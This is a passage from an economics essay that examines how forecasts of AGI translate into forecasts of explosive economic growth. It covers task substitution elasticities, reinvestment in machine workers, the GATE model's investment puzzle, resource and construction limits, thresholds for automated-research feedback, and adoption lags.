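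Jones and Tonetti's simulations challenge a forecaster who already has an AGI date less than they seem to. Their model generates its own automation path, which in the slow case leaves essential work for people well into the next century. The simulations therefore don't show that explosive growth would arrive decades after AGI in 2032. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2032 has to explain why automation will depart so sharply from its history, but once she has, she can't use the model's slow growth in her forecast.

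### Acemoglu's calculation

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2024) gives the best-known low estimate, using a shorter calculation. It multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect within ten years by the average cost saving on those tasks. This gives a rise in productivity of about 0.7% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

If flour makes up 5% of a baker's costs and becomes 14% cheaper, her total costs fall by 5% × 14%, or 0.7%. Likewise, a 14% saving on 5% of tasks across the economy would raise productivity by about 0.7%. This calculation is accurate for small savings whatever the elasticity of substitution between tasks, because small savings shift little spending from one task to another.

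Bottlenecks therefore don't explain why the answer is so small. If AI did that 5% of tasks at no cost, then with an elasticity of 0.3, output would rise by about 2% with the displaced workers idle, or about 8% with all the freed resources moved to other tasks. Neither gain would be noticeable in growth figures over ten years. If AI instead cut the cost of every task by 90%, the same resources would produce ten times as much.

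Acemoglu took his inputs from existing estimates of which tasks AI could help with and how much it saved on them. Those estimates describe the systems of the early 2020s, so his calculation estimates the effect of AI with roughly those abilities spreading through the economy over a decade. That is worth estimating, but using the 0.7% result as a forecast of growth after AGI would mean assuming both that AI can do everything and that it affects only a few per cent of tasks.

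Acemoglu's estimate is sensitive to its inputs, even for the question it addresses. According to Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and Bunel (2024) disputed some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his estimate. Potlogea and Ho place Acemoglu at the sceptical end of the debate over explosive growth, citing his forecast of less than 2% extra GDP in ten years. But much of the difference between him and the modellers at Epoch AI comes from what each assumes AI will be able to do.

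### How easily tasks substitute

Nobody has measured the elasticity between tasks directly. Economists usually rely on estimates of how readily firms substitute between capital and labour when their relative cost changes. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many such studies with a preferred value of 0.3, and individual papers with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They argue that these numbers are upper limits for the elasticity between tasks. When wages rise, a firm can use more of its existing machines, but it can also automate more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than the tasks are.

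GATE's default of 0.61 comes from the same type of evidence, a survey of studies with long-run values between 0.45 and 0.87. GATE takes a point inside that range and uses it as the elasticity between labour tasks. If Jones and Tonetti are right about the upper limit, the default is probably too high, and so are the ceilings in the first table.

The income earned by computers is separate evidence on how easily computing substitutes for other inputs. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of American business income going to computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. If computing substituted easily for other inputs, firms would have shifted their spending towards it as it got cheaper, and its share would have grown. The falling share is good evidence that the elasticity of substitution is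 below 1, at least for the things people have used computers for so far, but it doesn't show how far below.

The uncertainty matters far more at high levels of automation than at low ones. The next table gives the ceiling on the labour composite for ρ = −0.3 (an elasticity of 0.77) and ρ = −2 (an elasticity of 0.33, close to Jones and Tonetti's value).

| Share of tasks that become free | ρ = −0.3, workers move | ρ = −0.3, workers cannot move | ρ = −2, workers move | ρ = −2, workers cannot move |
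|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 70% | 184 | 55 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 21,544 | 2,154 | 32 | 3.2 |

The figure of 21,544 is not a forecast, because the economy would run short of machines, buildings and energy for the extra labour to use long before the labour composite grew that much. But it does show that with an elasticity near 0.8, the tasks left to people barely restrain output, and the limit is how fast capital can grow. With an elasticity near 0.3, those tasks restrain output severely until almost none are left.

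Where displaced workers go also matters more when elasticities are low. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI did all cognitive work for free, and that work accounts for a third of GDP, output would rise by only 18%. A similar calculation by Jones, reported in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), has GDP rising by 19% when AI replaces half of all inputs, which fits an elasticity of 0.2. The 18% figure assumes that displaced workers don't move to other work. If former cognitive workers doubled the labour available for the other work people do, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%. The realistic figure is lower because many of them would be less productive in their new jobs, as an accountant might be as an electrician. But over a decade or two, some would retrain and fewer young people would choose jobs like accountancy.

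These choices largely determine what a date for cognitive-only AGI implies for growth. In the earlier example, AI masters the cognitive tasks that make up 70% of the value of all work. If robots make no progress, the output ceiling is 7.3 times the starting level with ρ = −0.65 and workers who can move, but about 1.5 times with ρ = −2 and workers who can't. Reaching the ceiling over twenty years would mean growth of about 10% a year in the first case and 2% in the second, before any extra investment. If output instead grew 30% a year, it would reach the ceiling in about seven and a half years in the first case and a year and a half in the second.

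## Reinvestment: how fast machines can multiply once they replace labour

Once machines can do every task, output no longer has a ceiling, and growth depends on how quickly the economy turns its output into new machines.

### Growth when output builds the workers

While people do some of the work, investment has diminishing returns. Capital has an exponent of 0.35 in GATE, so doubling the number of machines and buildings raises output by only about 27% if the workforce stays the same. The next doubling costs twice as much and again adds 27%. Eventually the economy spends everything it saves on replacing worn-out equipment. A country that saves more ends up richer, but in the long run it doesn't grow faster.

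Full automation removes the diminishing returns, because adding machines also adds workers. Doubling the capital stock then doubles output, and the extra output can be reinvested to double the stock again. Trammell and Korinek measure the productivity of such an economy by how many machines one machine can build in a year.

The growth rate follows from simple accounting. Let K be the value of the capital stock, Y the output of a year, s the share of output that people save and invest, and δ the share of capital that wears out each year. Then:

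- yearly change in capital = s × Y − δ × K

Dividing by K gives the growth rate. If v is the capital-output ratio, K ÷ Y:

- growth rate = s ÷ v − δ

Output grows at the same rate as capital because v stays constant. The table assumes that 5% of capital wears out each year.

| Saving rate | Capital-output ratio | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 3.3% |
| 50% | 3 | 11.7% |
| 25% | 1.4 | 12.9% |
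| 50% | 1.4 | 30.7% |

The growth rate in the first row is close to the world economy's present rate. Full automation makes growth depend on investment, but does not by itself make it fast. GATE starts with $450 trillion of capital and $110 trillion of yearly output, a capital-to-output ratio of about 4. At that ratio, even saving 50% of output produces growth of only about 7%.

The ratio of capital to output could fall a long way, though, because a shortage of workers leaves a lot of today's capital idle. Suppose a factory worth $3 million adds $1 million a year to output on a single shift, a ratio of 3. If $1.2 million of machine workers could run it around the clock, $4.2 million of capital would produce $3 million a year, a ratio of 1.4. Whether the whole economy could do the same depends mainly on what a machine worker costs and how much other equipment it needs.

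### The price of a machine worker

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the price of an AI worker from the computing power of the human brain. A common best guess is that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they estimate that hardware with that capacity costs about $15,000. In their model, the economy invests in both AI workers and other capital, and growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. At a saving rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000, so their estimate barely meets the condition.

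This result requires no technological progress, but it is sensitive to the price of an AI worker. If the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, which is near the upper end of the estimates, an AI worker costs $150,000 and growth at a 20% saving rate drops to about 6%. GATE assumes about half as much computation per dollar as Erdil and Besiroglu do. An AI worker then costs $30,000, and 30% growth requires a saving rate of about 32%.

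In the model, AI workers also need very little equipment. If the economy divides its investment to maximise growth, each AI worker has about $6,400 of other capital, compared with about $420,000 for an American worker, yet produces more than a quarter as much as the American. That might be true of a software company, but it is hard to believe of a chip plant or a building site. The result follows from setting the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at exactly 1, but most of the estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite are well below 1.

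Machines can multiply faster as computation gets cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu cite evidence that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, so a tenfold fall takes about eight years. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2040 can therefore assume much cheaper machine workers than one who expects it in 2027, which implies a shorter gap between AGI and explosive growth, all else being equal.

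Machines could also improve in ways other than price. If each dollar of capital produces a little more every year, output grows at the rate of capital accumulation plus the rate of improvement, and accumulation speeds up because the capital-output ratio keeps falling. The next table assumes an initial ratio of 3 and 5% depreciation, and gives the number of years from full automation to 30% growth.

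| Yearly improvement in machines | 25% saving | 50% saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | never | never |
| 2% | 69 years | 34 years |
| 5% | 26 years | 12 years |
| 10% | 11 years | 4 years |

The same AGI date is therefore compatible with explosive growth in four years, in seventy, or never, even though machines do all the work in every row. Even if saving falls as people become richer, Trammell and Korinek show that, on the usual assumptions about household preferences, it cannot fall fast enough to prevent growth from accelerating while machines keep improving.

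### Increasing returns

Research is a reason to expect the improvement to continue. A second factory needs new machines and buildings but can reuse the first factory's design, so doubling every physical input should double output with no new ideas. If the richer economy also doubles its spending on research, output more than doubles. Erdil and Besiroglu use a US estimate which implies that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. Doubling capital and research together would then multiply output by about 2.5, and growth would speed up as the economy got larger.

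On the same estimate, growth keeps accelerating as long as doubling the inputs that investment can expand raises output by more than about 60%, so output does not need to double. Erdil and Besiroglu rate this argument as one of the stronger reasons to expect explosive growth, and it is fairly robust because few estimates of returns to scale are that low. But meeting the condition does not guarantee that growth accelerates quickly. An economy that starts at 3.3% growth could meet it and still take decades to reach 30%.

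### GATE's planner

The saving rate has been an assumption so far, but *GATE* calculates it. An imaginary planner who knows how AI will develop chooses investment to maximise the value of people's consumption over time, counting later consumption for less. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, AI hardware, hardware research, software research and all other capital, and divides computing between training AI and running it.

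A planner of this kind would save a great deal after full automation. If machines do all the work and the capital-output ratio is 3, they earn a third of their value each year, or 28% after depreciation. With GATE's default preferences, the standard rule for households that plan ahead then implies that consumption grows by about 16% a year. That requires saving about 63% of output, compared with about 27% worldwide today. Real households might not respond so strongly. Trammell and Korinek note that income would shift towards owners of capital, who tend to save more than wage earners, but also that in some models retirees hold most of the capital and spend it.

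Adjustment costs keep the planner from building everything at once. They are mild for ordinary capital. If the economy spends as much in one year as its whole capital stock is worth, GATE's formula turns about 73% of the money into new capital. (GATE's table of parameters says such spending loses about 70%, which appears to be a mistake.) The costs are much steeper for AI hardware. Adding chips worth 10% of the existing stock in a year costs about a third more than their list price. Adding 50% costs nearly four times the list price, and doubling the stock costs ten times. GATE justifies these costs by the complexity of the supply chain and by a study of 635 chip plants, which took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, depending on the region.

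GATE does not include the increasing returns that Erdil and Besiroglu describe for the whole economy. In models that rely on accumulation alone, growth typically levels off after full automation.

### The $25 trillion puzzle

Potlogea and Ho report that GATE's planner would have spent about $25 trillion on AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Three months earlier, Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* put the figure at nearly $20 trillion, or 20%. The planner spends this heavily long before AI produces much because AI could eventually do all the work for which people now earn about $50 trillion a year, so reaching full automation a year sooner is worth tens of trillions of dollars.

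Actual spending was far lower. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*, put the four companies' capital spending at $410 billion in 2025. That is about a sixtieth of GATE's $25 trillion, though it includes some buildings and equipment unrelated to AI and excludes other companies' investment. The $725 billion planned for 2026 is about a thirty-fourth. If spending kept rising by 77% a year, it would take about six more years to reach $25 trillion.

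The difference is probably much smaller when measured in chips. GATE cites an estimate that all the world's AI hardware could perform at most 3 × 10²⁹ operations a year, and hardware with that capacity would cost about $300 billion at the model's prices. Under its adjustment-cost formula, spending $25 trillion on hardware in one year would add about $600 billion worth of chips at list price. The planner is paying about forty times the normal price to get them sooner. No company would pay that much unless it expected to keep most of the benefit of earlier automation.

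Potlogea and Ho offer several explanations for the shortfall. One is that companies capture only part of the value of their research. GATE can represent this with an R&D wedge, a setting that makes research look less productive to the planner than it is. Making research look a tenth as productive barely changes investment in 2025. This tests the explanation only in part, because the wedge applies only to research on chips and algorithms. When a company buys chips to train a model, competitors may also push down the price of what the model can do, and GATE has no competing companies.

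Uncertainty matters more. When the planner also sees a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, investment falls to about 15% of world output, or roughly $16 trillion. That is still about forty times what the four companies spent. But this planner knows exactly how much computation each task needs, up to the point where progress might stop. Real investors do not know whether full automation needs 10³³ or 10⁴¹ operations, and that uncertainty alone could justify waiting.

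Some of the other explanations are hard to test. Investors may expect governments to restrict AI or tax its profits heavily, or they may be unwilling to act on a scenario with no precedent. Potlogea and Ho also accept that GATE may be misspecified in ways investors can see. They conclude that the puzzle is at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, leaving aside any harm from faster AI development.

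A large part of the answer is probably that the model leaves out robots. Epoch AI's announcement gives the 20% figure as an example of the unrealistic results this omission produces. Investors know that software alone cannot do physical work such as laying bricks, so they would expect a smaller and later return.

The puzzle also affects how forecasters can use GATE. Investment drives the model's growth path, and its default settings produce 23% growth in world output in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. A forecaster converting an AGI date into a growth forecast would do better to start from actual spending and use GATE to estimate what happens as that spending grows.

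### Land, energy and minerals

Some inputs are in fixed supply however much an economy invests. Trammell and Korinek add land to their model and let it earn a constant share of income. In the long run, growth then equals productivity growth divided by land's share. With a 5% share, which is about the most that natural resources earn now, productivity growth of 1% a year produces output growth of 20%, and 1.5% produces 30%. With a 10% share, 30% growth requires productivity growth of 3%. Adding land makes growth settle at a constant rate instead of accelerating indefinitely as machines steadily improve, unless productivity growth itself speeds up. GATE allows for a fixed input but gives it no weight by default, and Korinek and Suh include one in an extension.

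The share might not stay at 5%. If the economy cannot easily replace energy or land with other things, their share of income rises as machines multiply, and growth eventually slows towards the rate at which people learn to use resources more efficiently. Trammell and Korinek point out that energy is much harder to replace over short periods than over long ones. This is a problem for forecasts of explosive growth, because an economy that doubles every two or three years has little time to adapt.

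The physical room for expansion is large. Sunlight brings more than 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth's surface as people use, and towns and cities cover about 1.5 million of the roughly 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that output could grow at least a hundredfold with no improvement in efficiency. A hundredfold increase would take less than 18 years at 30% growth a year, so total land and sunlight affect how long explosive growth can last more than they affect whether it can begin.

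The speed of the energy build-out is a separate problem, because data centres can't use sunlight without solar panels, storage and power lines. GATE lists electricity among the omitted constraints that could affect when and how much AI is used. A power shortage would delay the acceleration, and if generating capacity grew more slowly than everything else, the shortage would also lower the peak growth rate.

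Minerals also seem unlikely to cap growth permanently. Trammell and Korinek argue that the rare-earth metals in electronics are spread thinly throughout the Earth's crust, so an economy with enough energy could keep extracting them. Growth could still be delayed if mines and refineries open slowly.

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider bottlenecks that nobody has thought of. Growth has accelerated about thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and one new bottleneck has appeared in that time, when population stopped growing in step with output. A simple statistical rule then gives a 40% chance of another before growth accelerates tenfold. They think the chance is substantially lower, partly because a growing stock of AI workers could produce a burst of explosive growth anyway. The 40% figure is weak evidence either way because it is based on one event.

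### Construction times and robots

Construction time lowers the growth rate as well as delaying growth. If each machine takes two years to build, the machines that come into use this year depend on investment from two years ago, when the economy was smaller. With 50% saving and a capital-output ratio of about 1.4, growth settles at about 19% a year instead of 30%. The same lag has a smaller effect in a slower economy, reducing growth from 11.7% to about 9%.

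Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly in their model. That may be right if AI workers are very cheap, but an economy that would only just reach 30% growth without delays falls well short of it with them. They also point out that China sustained growth of about 10% a year and once reached about 15%, so the world would need only to double China's best year, with AI helping to build. But China could buy advanced machinery from richer countries, while a whole world expanding at once would have to make all its own.

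The formula for a fully automated economy does not apply until robots can do physical work, and after that the price of robots affects how fast the economy grows. Erdil and Besiroglu leave robots out of their estimate of $15,000 per machine worker, but mention that an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding cost about $100,000 in the mid-2010s. If three in ten machine workers needed one, the average cost per worker would rise to $45,000, and growth in their model at 20% saving would fall from 30% to about 14%. Erdil and Besiroglu expect robots to become cheaper as factories make more of them, but don't claim to know by how much.

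High robot prices would probably not stop reinvestment from starting. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, a robot is worth building once its cost is low enough relative to the amount of capital per worker. The world has about $125,000 of capital per worker by GATE's figures, so a robot that could fully replace a worker would be worth building if it cost less than about $250,000.

Machines could start to multiply before they can do everything. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines do all the work of making more machines, such as mining, chip-making and construction, while people still provide much of what consumers buy. If the capital stock grows at 30% a year and capital has an exponent of one third in the production of consumer goods, consumption grows at 10% a year. They set this case aside because it requires the elasticity of substitution between capital and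 labour in consumer goods to be exactly 1. If it were below 1, the work left to people would limit consumption however fast the machines multiplied.

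## Automated research and the condition for explosive growth

Investment in a fully automated economy raises output in proportion to the machines it adds. Research can raise output by more, because one improvement to a chip design raises the output of every chip built from it. But improvements get harder to find, so automated research speeds up growth only if it produces them faster than the difficulty increases.

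### Diminishing returns to research

Economists express this difficulty as a number, β (beta). After research has improved a technology by 1%, keeping progress at the same pace takes β% more research effort. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses a β of 3.1 for research that raises productivity across the economy, 1 for AI software and 0.2 for computer hardware. With these values, permanently doubling research effort would eventually raise general productivity by 25%, double the efficiency of AI software and multiply the performance of hardware by 32.

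AI could keep adding to research effort if its own improvements supplied the extra labour. Suppose AI does all software research on a fixed set of chips. Software that runs 1% more efficiently provides 1% more AI research labour. Progress accelerates if β is below 1 and slows down if β is above 1. For example, the extra labour supports a further 2% improvement if β is 0.5, but only 0.5% if β is 2.

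### The condition

The amount of AI labour depends on how many chips the economy buys, how fast they run and how efficiently the software uses them. Hardware research makes chips faster, software research makes AI more efficient, and general research raises output, which pays for more chips. Each kind of research therefore adds to the AI labour available for all three.

Let f be the share of the work in a sector that AI actually does. In simplified form, growth keeps accelerating if:

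- f(software research) ÷ 1 + f(hardware research) ÷ 0.2 + f(general research) ÷ (3.1 × 0.65) + f(goods and services) > 1

The 0.65 is labour's share of income. It appears because a more productive economy also accumulates more ordinary capital, which makes general research count for more. Automating the production of goods and services counts one for one, since it adds output without needing new ideas.

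The four shares therefore have weights of 1, 5, about 0.5 and 1, which add up to 7.5. If AI does 10% of the work everywhere, a 1% increase in AI labour leads to a further 0.75%, then 0.56%, and so on, until the total is 4%. If it does 13.3%, each round is as large as the one before and the total has no limit. The simplified condition reproduces the thresholds that Davidson and colleagues report:

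| Work that AI does | Combined weight | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors equally | 7.5 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 | 100% |

Hardware research accounts for two-thirds of the combined weight, so the 13% threshold depends heavily on how easily chips can keep improving. If β for hardware were 0.5, the threshold would be about 22%. Chip research also requires experiments and expensive factories, so automating a fifth of it may be much harder than automating a fifth of programming.

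### Why the condition gives no date

Davidson and colleagues call growth explosive when its rate keeps rising, even if that rate is still far below 30%. The effects of automation also build up gradually before the threshold. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues on the same research, reports that automating 8% of tasks is enough to double the long-run growth rate.

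The dates can vary widely even among economies that satisfy the condition. Suppose every 1% rise in output raises the growth rate by 1% of its current value, so that 3% growth becomes 3.03%. The economy then takes about 30 years to go from 3% to 30% growth. If the growth rate rises by only 0.1% of its value each time, the same change takes about 300 years. Davidson and colleagues likewise say in their column that output near the threshold may take many decades to diverge.

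Crossing the threshold may not be visible either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback with a "reproduction number", like the one used for infections, to show whether an improvement leads to larger or smaller ones later. The paper concludes that the feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration, and that progress can also be rapid without self-amplifying feedback, for instance because budgets are growing.

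### The six-year simulation

To predict when growth would become explosive, a modeller must also specify how fast everything in the model is growing at the start. Davidson and colleagues do this in a simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI. When AI does all software research and 5% of the work in every other sector, the simulation reaches a singularity, the point where output becomes infinite, within six years. Growth would pass 30% a year some time before that.

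Full automation of software research brings the sum in the condition to exactly 1, and the 5% elsewhere adds about 0.33, so the result has some margin. The sum would still exceed 1 if doubling research effort less than doubled software efficiency, as long as β for software stayed below about 1.5.

The timing is more sensitive to the assumptions. The column cites evidence that the compute needed for a given level of AI performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012, and that the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. These rates are many times faster than economic growth, which probably explains much of the difference between six years and several decades. If all the starting rates were half as high, the simulated timeline would be about twelve years. The recent growth in compute also comes from spending that has grown much faster than the economy,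 and that spending growth will have to slow unless AI raises output enough to pay for it.

The six years also start only once AI does all software research, so a forecaster has to estimate that date separately. The simulation's production function sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks to exactly 1, which assumes that enough work on automated tasks can always make up for a shortage of human work on the others.

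### How fast automation must advance

If the elasticity is below 1, AI labour matters less and less as it becomes plentiful, an effect that Davidson and colleagues call "endogenous dampening". They show that this dampening doesn't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

The production function used earlier for the output ceilings shows roughly how fast that is. Once machines do most tasks, the share of tasks left to people must fall by (1 − σ)% for each 1% increase in AI labour, or the feedback weakens. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. The next table gives the share of the remaining human tasks that machines must take over each year.

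| Growth of AI labour per year | Elasticity of 0.61 | Elasticity of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6% | 6.5% |
| 100% (doubling) | 24% | 38% |
| 900% (tenfold) | 59% | 80% |

Jones and Tonetti estimated that automation in the American private sector has advanced by 1.7% a year since 1950, which is too slow for any row of the table. The required rate also rises as AI labour grows faster, so automation has to accelerate. A forecaster who starts from an AGI date has already assumed this acceleration. Bottlenecks then delay it but don't prevent it, provided that the forecaster's definition of AGI includes the physical work of making chips and power stations.

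### Bottlenecks inside research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) studies the same problem within a single research field. (He is not the Jones of Jones and Tonetti.) He models how much faster a field would advance, for the same budget, if AI did more of the research tasks or did them better.

In his central example, the elasticity between research tasks is 0.5 and a third of research spending goes on machines and other non-labour inputs. If everything those inputs now do became infinitely productive, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. If AI could replace only half of the non-labour inputs, because telescopes and laboratories still had to be built, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

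Much larger gains require AI to take over work that people do now. With infinitely productive machines, automating a quarter of human research tasks makes progress 4 times as fast, and automating 90% makes it 225 times as fast. A tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over about half of human research tasks, no matter how good it is at them. If AI takes over 80%, it only needs to be about ten times as productive as machines are now for the same acceleration.

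By the same formula, infinitely productive machines that also took over 13% of human research tasks would roughly triple the speed of research and then have no further effect. In Davidson and colleagues' model, automating 13% of tasks everywhere is enough for growth to accelerate without limit. The difference comes almost entirely from the elasticity, which is 0.5 in the first model and 1 in the second.

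Some evidence supports the lower value. Jones cites a study that estimated this parameter for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found about 0.5 in the median field. The study compared research teams with different members, so it measured how far a strong colleague can make up for a weak one. Machines might substitute for people more easily or less easily than that. Jones also points out that a computer needs only a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. This shows that greatly speeding up one task does little to speed up research, but not what would happen if machines took over most of the tasks at once.

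Jones expects the limits to vary by field. AI could greatly speed up mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but it would do less for drug development or particle physics, which depend on experiments. This matters for the explosion condition because hardware research has the largest weight in it and probably involves more experimental work than software research.

### Returns to software research

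Software research needs no factories, so it is the most likely place for a fast feedback loop. Its weight in the condition is 1 ÷ β, but researchers disagree about that number. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI compares published estimates with his own in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). He calls 1 ÷ β the returns to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The last column below applies Davidson and colleagues' condition to each estimate.

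| Evidence | Returns (range) | Share of software research AI must do |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | Not possible with software alone |
| Computation needed to run or train AI at a fixed performance (Tadepalli) | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | 93% |
| Computer vision | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | 83% |
| Language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 53% |

These differences determine whether a software-only explosion is possible, but they barely change the threshold for automation everywhere, which stays between 12% and 14% because hardware has so much weight.

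Much of the disagreement is about how fast algorithms have improved. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates that range from 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times a year for all the methods used to build and run AI. If research effort has tripled every year, as they assume, these figures imply returns of 0.4 to 2.1. The growth of research effort is uncertain too. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may have grown much faster recently than in the past.

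### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the software feedback loop directly. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, and multiply three numbers:

- returns to research × the gain in research effort from one more index point × the index points gained from better algorithms

The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. They put the returns to research at 1, and the index gains about 6.5 points each time algorithms improve by a factor of about 2.7. Each index point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%. Based on how much engineers say AI speeds up their work, they roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since the launch of coding agents. On these figures, the loop cannot yet sustain an acceleration alone, but it appears to be getting stronger.

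The result depends on the disputed returns. If they are 1.89, as estimated for language models, the threshold is about 8%, below the estimated effect of 9%, so the loop is already strong enough. If they are 0.83, the threshold is about 19%, more than twice the estimated effect. The 9% is also uncertain because it rests on people's own reports of their productivity. Cunningham and colleagues cite gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a survey of technical workers by the evaluation organisation METR, and of about 4 times in a document that Anthropic published about its model Claude Mythos Preview. They think the size of these gains is hard to interpret but the upward trend is clear.

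Tadepalli separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. A single index of progress combines the two. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold research back. If only capability improves, the same compute is spread over more tasks and supplies no more labour in total. A software explosion therefore requires both to improve fast enough.

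He estimates capability progress from METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that AI completes with a 50% success rate. From the mix of short and long tasks in research, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the research work that still needs people. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software. On those figures, software progress alone removes about 69% of the remaining human research work each year. Because efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, the rule above requires that work to fall by only about 30% a year. Capability is therefore improving well above the required rate, with returns of 3.45 compared with the 1 needed.

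Efficiency is much closer to the threshold, with returns of 1.07. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs over their plausible ranges, a software explosion occurred in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He says this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only span the published evidence. The more reliable finding is that efficiency was the limiting factor in 80% of the simulations. Explosions occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

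The capability estimate may be too optimistic. Tadepalli infers how research work divides between short and long tasks from the 96 tasks that METR chose for testing AI, which may not resemble the work of an AI laboratory. He also assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon, but a short task that requires good judgement may be harder than a long routine one. His model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, but laboratories also need compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on training runs that did not produce its released models. If experiments are the bottleneck, more AI researchers would not help much.

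### Fast progress in AI, slow growth in output

AI could improve very rapidly without much effect on the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. The software loop needs only narrow capabilities. AI may become extremely good at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as optimising code or proving theorems, while improving slowly at work for which good training data is scarce.

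Bottlenecks could keep the effect on output small even if AI progress were unprecedented. Suppose a software explosion makes AI free and unlimited at tasks that account for 5% of the world's work, and adds nothing elsewhere. With GATE's default elasticity and workers who can move to other jobs, world output would rise by about 9%. If this took six years, growth would be about 1.4 percentage points higher during that time and then return to normal.

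Benjamin Jones calls this problem a "double bottleneck". Slow tasks hold back progress within each research field, and slow fields hold back the economy. A tenfold acceleration in AI research, or even in several sciences, would not make the economy grow ten times as fast unless most other kinds of research also sped up.

The software explosion might also stop early. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves some parts of AI development while others limit overall progress. If two steps each use half the compute in a training run and AI eliminates the compute needed for one, the run becomes only twice as efficient. Some steps also have a natural limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

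The economy could also speed up without a software explosion. In Davidson and colleagues' model, automating a fifth of hardware research is enough. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in which AI raises output, and the extra output funds more chips and data, which improve AI even if algorithms don't improve. A single company can run a version of this loop on its own revenue or investors' money, so AI can improve quickly long before it visibly affects world output.

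For these reasons, forecasters need separate models to predict when AI research will be automated and when economic growth will speed up. In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill study self-improvement in order to forecast AI capabilities, and the basic version of their model needs no information about output. To forecast growth from those capabilities, a forecaster has to estimate which tasks outside AI research the new systems can do, how much of the economy those tasks make up, and how quickly the supply of chips, power stations and robots can grow.

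## Adoption lags: from what AI can do to what it does

AI that could do a task at a profit adds nothing to output until firms start using it. Slow adoption delays the acceleration in growth and can spread the gain over so many years that growth never reaches 30%.

### Where the models put the lag

Davidson's definition of "readily" allows firms a year to adjust, but his simulations otherwise assume that people deploy AI as soon as it exists. Two years before AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks, world output in the median simulation is doubling every 2.4 years. He notes that this omission of deployment lags strongly suggests that such growth rates are too high.

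He corrects for this by judgement. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he expects AI to take about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. He thinks actual use will take about ten years to rise from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%. He expects this lag because new technologies usually take decades to affect GDP growth, workers will try to block systems that would replace them, and people will hesitate to hand important decisions to AI even with strong evidence that it is safe.

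Davidson expects much shorter lags in AI research and chip production, which face fewer regulations and have no wary customers to win over. If he is right, AI keeps improving while the rest of the economy catches up, so slow adoption lengthens the implied gap between AGI and explosive growth. It may also delay AGI somewhat, because it reduces the revenue available to develop new systems.

In *GATE*, the planner puts AI to work on a task as soon as it has the computing power and finds it worthwhile. Building chips and other capital quickly is expensive, which slows the planner down, but the model leaves out the time it takes to rewrite contracts or persuade regulators. It also can't represent a company that withholds a capable system for strategic reasons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On not feeling the AGI* that by ignoring regulatory, legal and social frictions, Epoch AI left out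 what people most need to know, which is what to expect if AI progress doesn't run away. That seems a fair objection to using the model to predict dates.

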